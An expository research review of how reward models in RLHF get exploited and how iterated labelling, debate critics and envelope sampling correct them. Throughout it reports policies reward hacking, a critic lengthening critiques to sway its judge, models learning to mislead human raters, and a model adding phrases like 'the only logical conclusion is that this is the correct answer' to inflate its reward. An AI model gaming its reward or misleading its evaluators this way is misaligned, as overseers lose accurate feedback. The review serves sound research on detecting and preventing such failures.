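If ten prompts draw the same harmful reply from a chatbot, an outsider has ten ways to misuse it. But when a reward model gives points for extra spaces, ten answers that gain from this reveal only one flaw, even if they cover different subjects and their embeddings are far apart. Counting the distinct traits that wrongly earn points is therefore a better measure of a reward model search than the distance between answers.

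Users can also send a chatbot any prompt, but an overrated answer affects training only if the policy produces it. Of the 17 candidate biases that Wang and colleagues found, 7 appeared in fewer than 2% of ordinary answers, and none of the sampled answers had triple spaces. False claims to have searched for information appeared in about 15% of answers to questions about invented events, so a policy could start to exploit that bias almost immediately. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases, but they think the rare ones are still worth knowing about because nobody can reliably predict which ones training will bring out.

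## Do the failures that are found get corrected?

Finding an overrated answer leads to a correction only if someone labels the answer correctly, the reward model learns from the label, and the policy stops giving similar answers. Retraining on adversarial examples can correct failures that a search finds, but the more common approach is iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect labels on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again.

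### Four rounds of new labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well this works. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts and the gold model labelled them. They then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds.

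The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward at similar divergences. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Part of this advantage probably comes from having four times as many labels. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also avoided the collapse, even though they had no more labels than the first reward model. So labels on a trained policy's answers are more useful than labels on the original policy's answers.

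Average scores don't show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy's answers became very different from those in the comparison data. New labels correct the reward model around the previous policy's answers, but further training then leads the next policy to give different ones.

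### Policies that do not recover

Training on a better reward model does not always fix a policy that has already exploited a worse one. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round, with the same rule for combining labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers.

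Averaging the trained policy's weights with its initial weights helped in most runs but did not fix the worst ones. Restarting was the safest choice, although it discards anything useful the policy has learned.

An exploration bonus might help a policy whose outputs have lost variety, but Wolf and colleagues did not test one. Their policies explored passively, and the gold model labelled whatever they produced. A bonus could show the labeller more failures in early rounds, but it could also give the policy more errors to exploit before the next labels arrive.

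No published experiment seems to have added an uncertainty bonus to this kind of loop and tracked both rewards from round to round. Such an experiment would need to set the size of the bonus carefully. Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.0001. At that value, the optimistic formula that Hahami and colleagues derived adds 5,000 times the variance of the reward, so a standard deviation of only 0.1 points would add 50 points to an answer's reward.

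### When the labeller misses the flaw

The gold model in these experiments was right by definition, but human labellers make mistakes. Random mistakes weaken a correction without reversing it. If every labeller would reject a bad answer but picks it by mistake 20% of the time, the Bradley-Terry fit converges to a gap of about 1.4 points against that answer, which is too small but has the right sign. But if 60% of labellers find the bad answer more convincing, the fit converges to a gap of 0.4 points in its favour.

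Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known study of this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results within 3 to 10 minutes. On the story questions, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after training with a reward model made for the task. With a reward model based on general chat preferences, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The answers were hardly more accurate after training.

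These results now look much weaker. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories. Under these conditions the policy could not learn to answer correctly, so training mainly rewarded persuasive argument.

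The critics repaired the set-up that used the general reward model by supplying the full stories, switching to a newer language model and having it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human study or test the other two set-ups, so it is still unknown how much training would mislead people if it were set up properly.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online annotators to choose between two answers and then justify their choice. In 200 trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They noticed in only 9% of these trials. This suggests that asking for a written justification is a poor way to catch wrong labels, though it doesn't measure how often ordinary labels are wrong.

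Wu also flipped labels at random before training reward models. Flipping 10% of labels lowered accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice. For a small model, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%. Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

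That is a problem for query rules that favour closely matched pairs, because labellers are probably least reliable on those pairs. In Wu's tests of language models as judges, the models were also more likely to accept a false account of their own choice when their preference had been weak.

People's errors can also be systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Averaging more labels from the same people would not remove this kind of bias.

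Developers can try to help the labeller instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems with a weaker, frozen language model as the judge. When the judge saw only the policy's solutions, reward rose while the policy's accuracy eventually fell. The researchers then trained the same policy to also act as a critic, which earns reward when the judge rejects a solution. When the judge could read these critiques, its accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer. The policy's peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers.

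In early runs without a word limit, the critic itself exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they think training a critic without a similar restriction will probably lead to judge-hacking by default. The cap also stops the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

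### When accurate labels reinforce a bias

A comparison records which answer a labeller prefers but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show that a bias can spread as a result, even if every label is accurate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either good answers that mentioned "AI" or worse answers that did not. They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

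In 41% of the resulting comparisons, the preferred answer mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. People who labelled answers the same way produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1.3%. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's comparisons learned to favour the word itself, and reinforcement learning raised the share of answers containing it from 19% to 100%. The method also worked in best-of-$n$ tests with sexist claims, brand promotion and statements about self-preservation.

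Removing the bias from the reward model is not enough. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that preferred answers *without* "AI" when the two answers were otherwise similar. Selecting the highest-scoring answers still made the word more common. The reason is a general condition on how traits spread, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies for sycophancy and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises. If a share $q$ of the starting policy's answers to a prompt have some trait, then as training begins to act on the reward, that share changes at the rate

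$$\frac{dq}{d(1/\beta)} = q(1-q)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient and the two averages are the rewards of answers with and without the trait. The averages reflect everything about the answers. Suppose a reward model takes off half a point for mentioning "AI", but the answers that mention it are two points better in other ways. The difference is then 1.5 points, and the word spreads.

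Iterated RLHF suppressed the bias only in the fifth round, and by then the answers were also improving more slowly. The early rounds failed because nearly every answer from the policy already mentioned "AI", so both answers in a new comparison usually contained the word and the labels gave no information about it. But the new comparisons gradually diluted the original biased ones.

A better choice of pairs might have corrected the bias sooner. When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers that said much the same thing, one with the word "AI" and one without, it preferred the one without 79% of the time. The policy's own samples seldom formed such pairs, because its answers without the word were also worse. It is still unclear whether ordinary training produces such strong links between quality and bias. A small share of biased examples may be enough, though, since replacing 5% of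 an ordinary preference dataset with biased pairs made the reward model amplify the bias in one test.

### Labelling what training would make common

The order of training and labelling also matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., October 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a method for developers who can afford only a few expert labels. The expert supplies the labels before the final training run. Developers use them to correct the judge, then train the original model against the corrected judge.

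To decide which answers to label, the method considers a set $\mathcal F$ of reward functions that differ from the judge by no more than a chosen amount. For each answer it takes the highest probability that a policy trained on any of these functions would give it, and it samples answers in proportion:

$$\rho^*(y) \;\propto\; \max_{f\in\mathcal F}\, \pi_f(y)$$

An answer is therefore likely to reach the expert if some plausible version of the reward would make it common. The justification is a bound on how much worse the final policy is than one trained on the true reward $h$. If $r$ is the corrected judge and the expert labels answers drawn from a distribution $\rho$, then

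$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C(\rho)\; \mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r), \qquad C(\rho) = \max_{f\in\mathcal F,\; y}\frac{\pi_f(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

The variance measures the remaining error on the kind of answers the expert labelled. The factor $C$ is large when training could make some answer far more common than it was among the labelled answers. Envelope sampling minimizes $C$ if the true reward and the corrected judge both lie in $\mathcal F$. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that developers usually cannot check whether they do.

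In practice, developers first train a policy against the uncorrected judge, sample answers from it, and favour those that are rare even among its samples. Alternatively, they can train a separate policy with a bonus for those rare answers. This is effectively an exploration bonus, but only the policy that supplies queries receives it. The final policy is trained from the original model again, so the first policy's exploits do not carry over.

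In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from recorded visits, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and labelled eight notes, and another model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. When the labelled notes came from the original model, later training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When they were chosen by envelope sampling, the share fell to 1.0%.

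A second experiment used questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer. The starting model was wrong 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement, and optimising against it without any correction raised the error rate to 37.7%. The researchers also tested the simplest alternative, which is to label ordinary samples from the policy trained on the uncorrected judge, as iterated RLHF does:

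| Source of labelled answers | Wrong answers after 256 labels | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, after a shorter training run |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | 29 of 192 |
| Policy trained on the uncorrected judge | 4.8% | 1 of 192 |
| Envelope sampling | 2.1% | 4 of 192 |

Most of the benefit came from labelling answers after some optimisation. On the clinical notes, the extra weight on rare answers added nothing, and notes from the simpler method contained fewer unsupported claims. The question task also favours envelope sampling, because each question had only two possible answers and the method picked them about equally often. Envelope sampling needed about 450 draws to label all 116 answers at least once, while the original model needed more than 14,000. Labelling both answers to every question directly would have taken only 116 labels.

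The weighting matters more when a judge has several errors of different sizes. In one simulation, the judge overrated four kinds of bad answer, with rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. With a KL coefficient of 1 and equal starting probabilities, a policy trained on this judge would give the first kind 20 times as often as the second and about 150 times as often as the third. Labels on the policy's answers would correct the largest error and leave the others for later rounds, which is roughly what happened. By contrast, 64 labels from envelope sampling removed nearly all of the loss.

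### How many labels does a correction need?

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how far each label generalises. Eight notes were enough when a language model could turn them into a general rule against inventing vital signs. In the question task, each label corrected only the answer it was attached to. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that if a flaw takes $K$ separate forms and each needs its own label, no sampling method can succeed with many fewer than $K\log K$ labels. If the original model gives a bad answer with probability $\varepsilon$, sampling from it takes about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many labels, or about 33 times as many when $\varepsilon$ is 3%.

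Labels also have to arrive before the exploit has spread. Suppose an exploit's share of the policy's answers grows exponentially at a rate $g$ per training step, and labellers judge $n$ random answers per step. By the time the exploit's share reaches $q$, they will have seen about $nq/g$ copies. With ten labels per step and an exploit that doubles every ten steps, they see about 14 copies by the time it reaches 10% of answers. If it doubles every step, they see only one or two. A faster-growing exploit therefore requires proportionally more labels per step, or query rules that select it more often than random sampling does.

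Developers cannot infer how fast hacking will grow from the starting policy alone, because the training settings also affect it. Deng and colleagues point out that even a policy that hacks little at first may discover an exploit and amplify it quickly.

One encouraging result suggests that a few reliable checks can do much to prevent reward exploitation. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics, using the model's own estimate of the probability that each answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but collapsed after much longer training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four different models did not prevent the collapse. Showing the evaluator the true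 answer on 10% of prompts kept accuracy stable, and showing it on 1% worked almost as well.

Showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of prompts may have been enough because the reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability that the answer was correct. An exploit that raises this probability from 90% to 99% gains only about 0.1 points. If the evaluator can see the true answer and gives a wrong one a probability of 1 in 10,000, the wrong answer loses about 9 points. One such check in every hundred prompts would then nearly cancel what the exploit gains on the others. A reward with a narrower range would require more checks, and an expert would have to supply the checks for tasks without a known answer.

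A correction can also become less effective if training runs longer than it did during the repair. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human preferences to learn corrections to flawed reward functions, then trained new policies from scratch on the results. The corrections generally still worked for the new policies. Longer training improved the policy further in a pandemic simulation, but in a blood glucose control task, the policy got worse when it was trained for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training the new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair.
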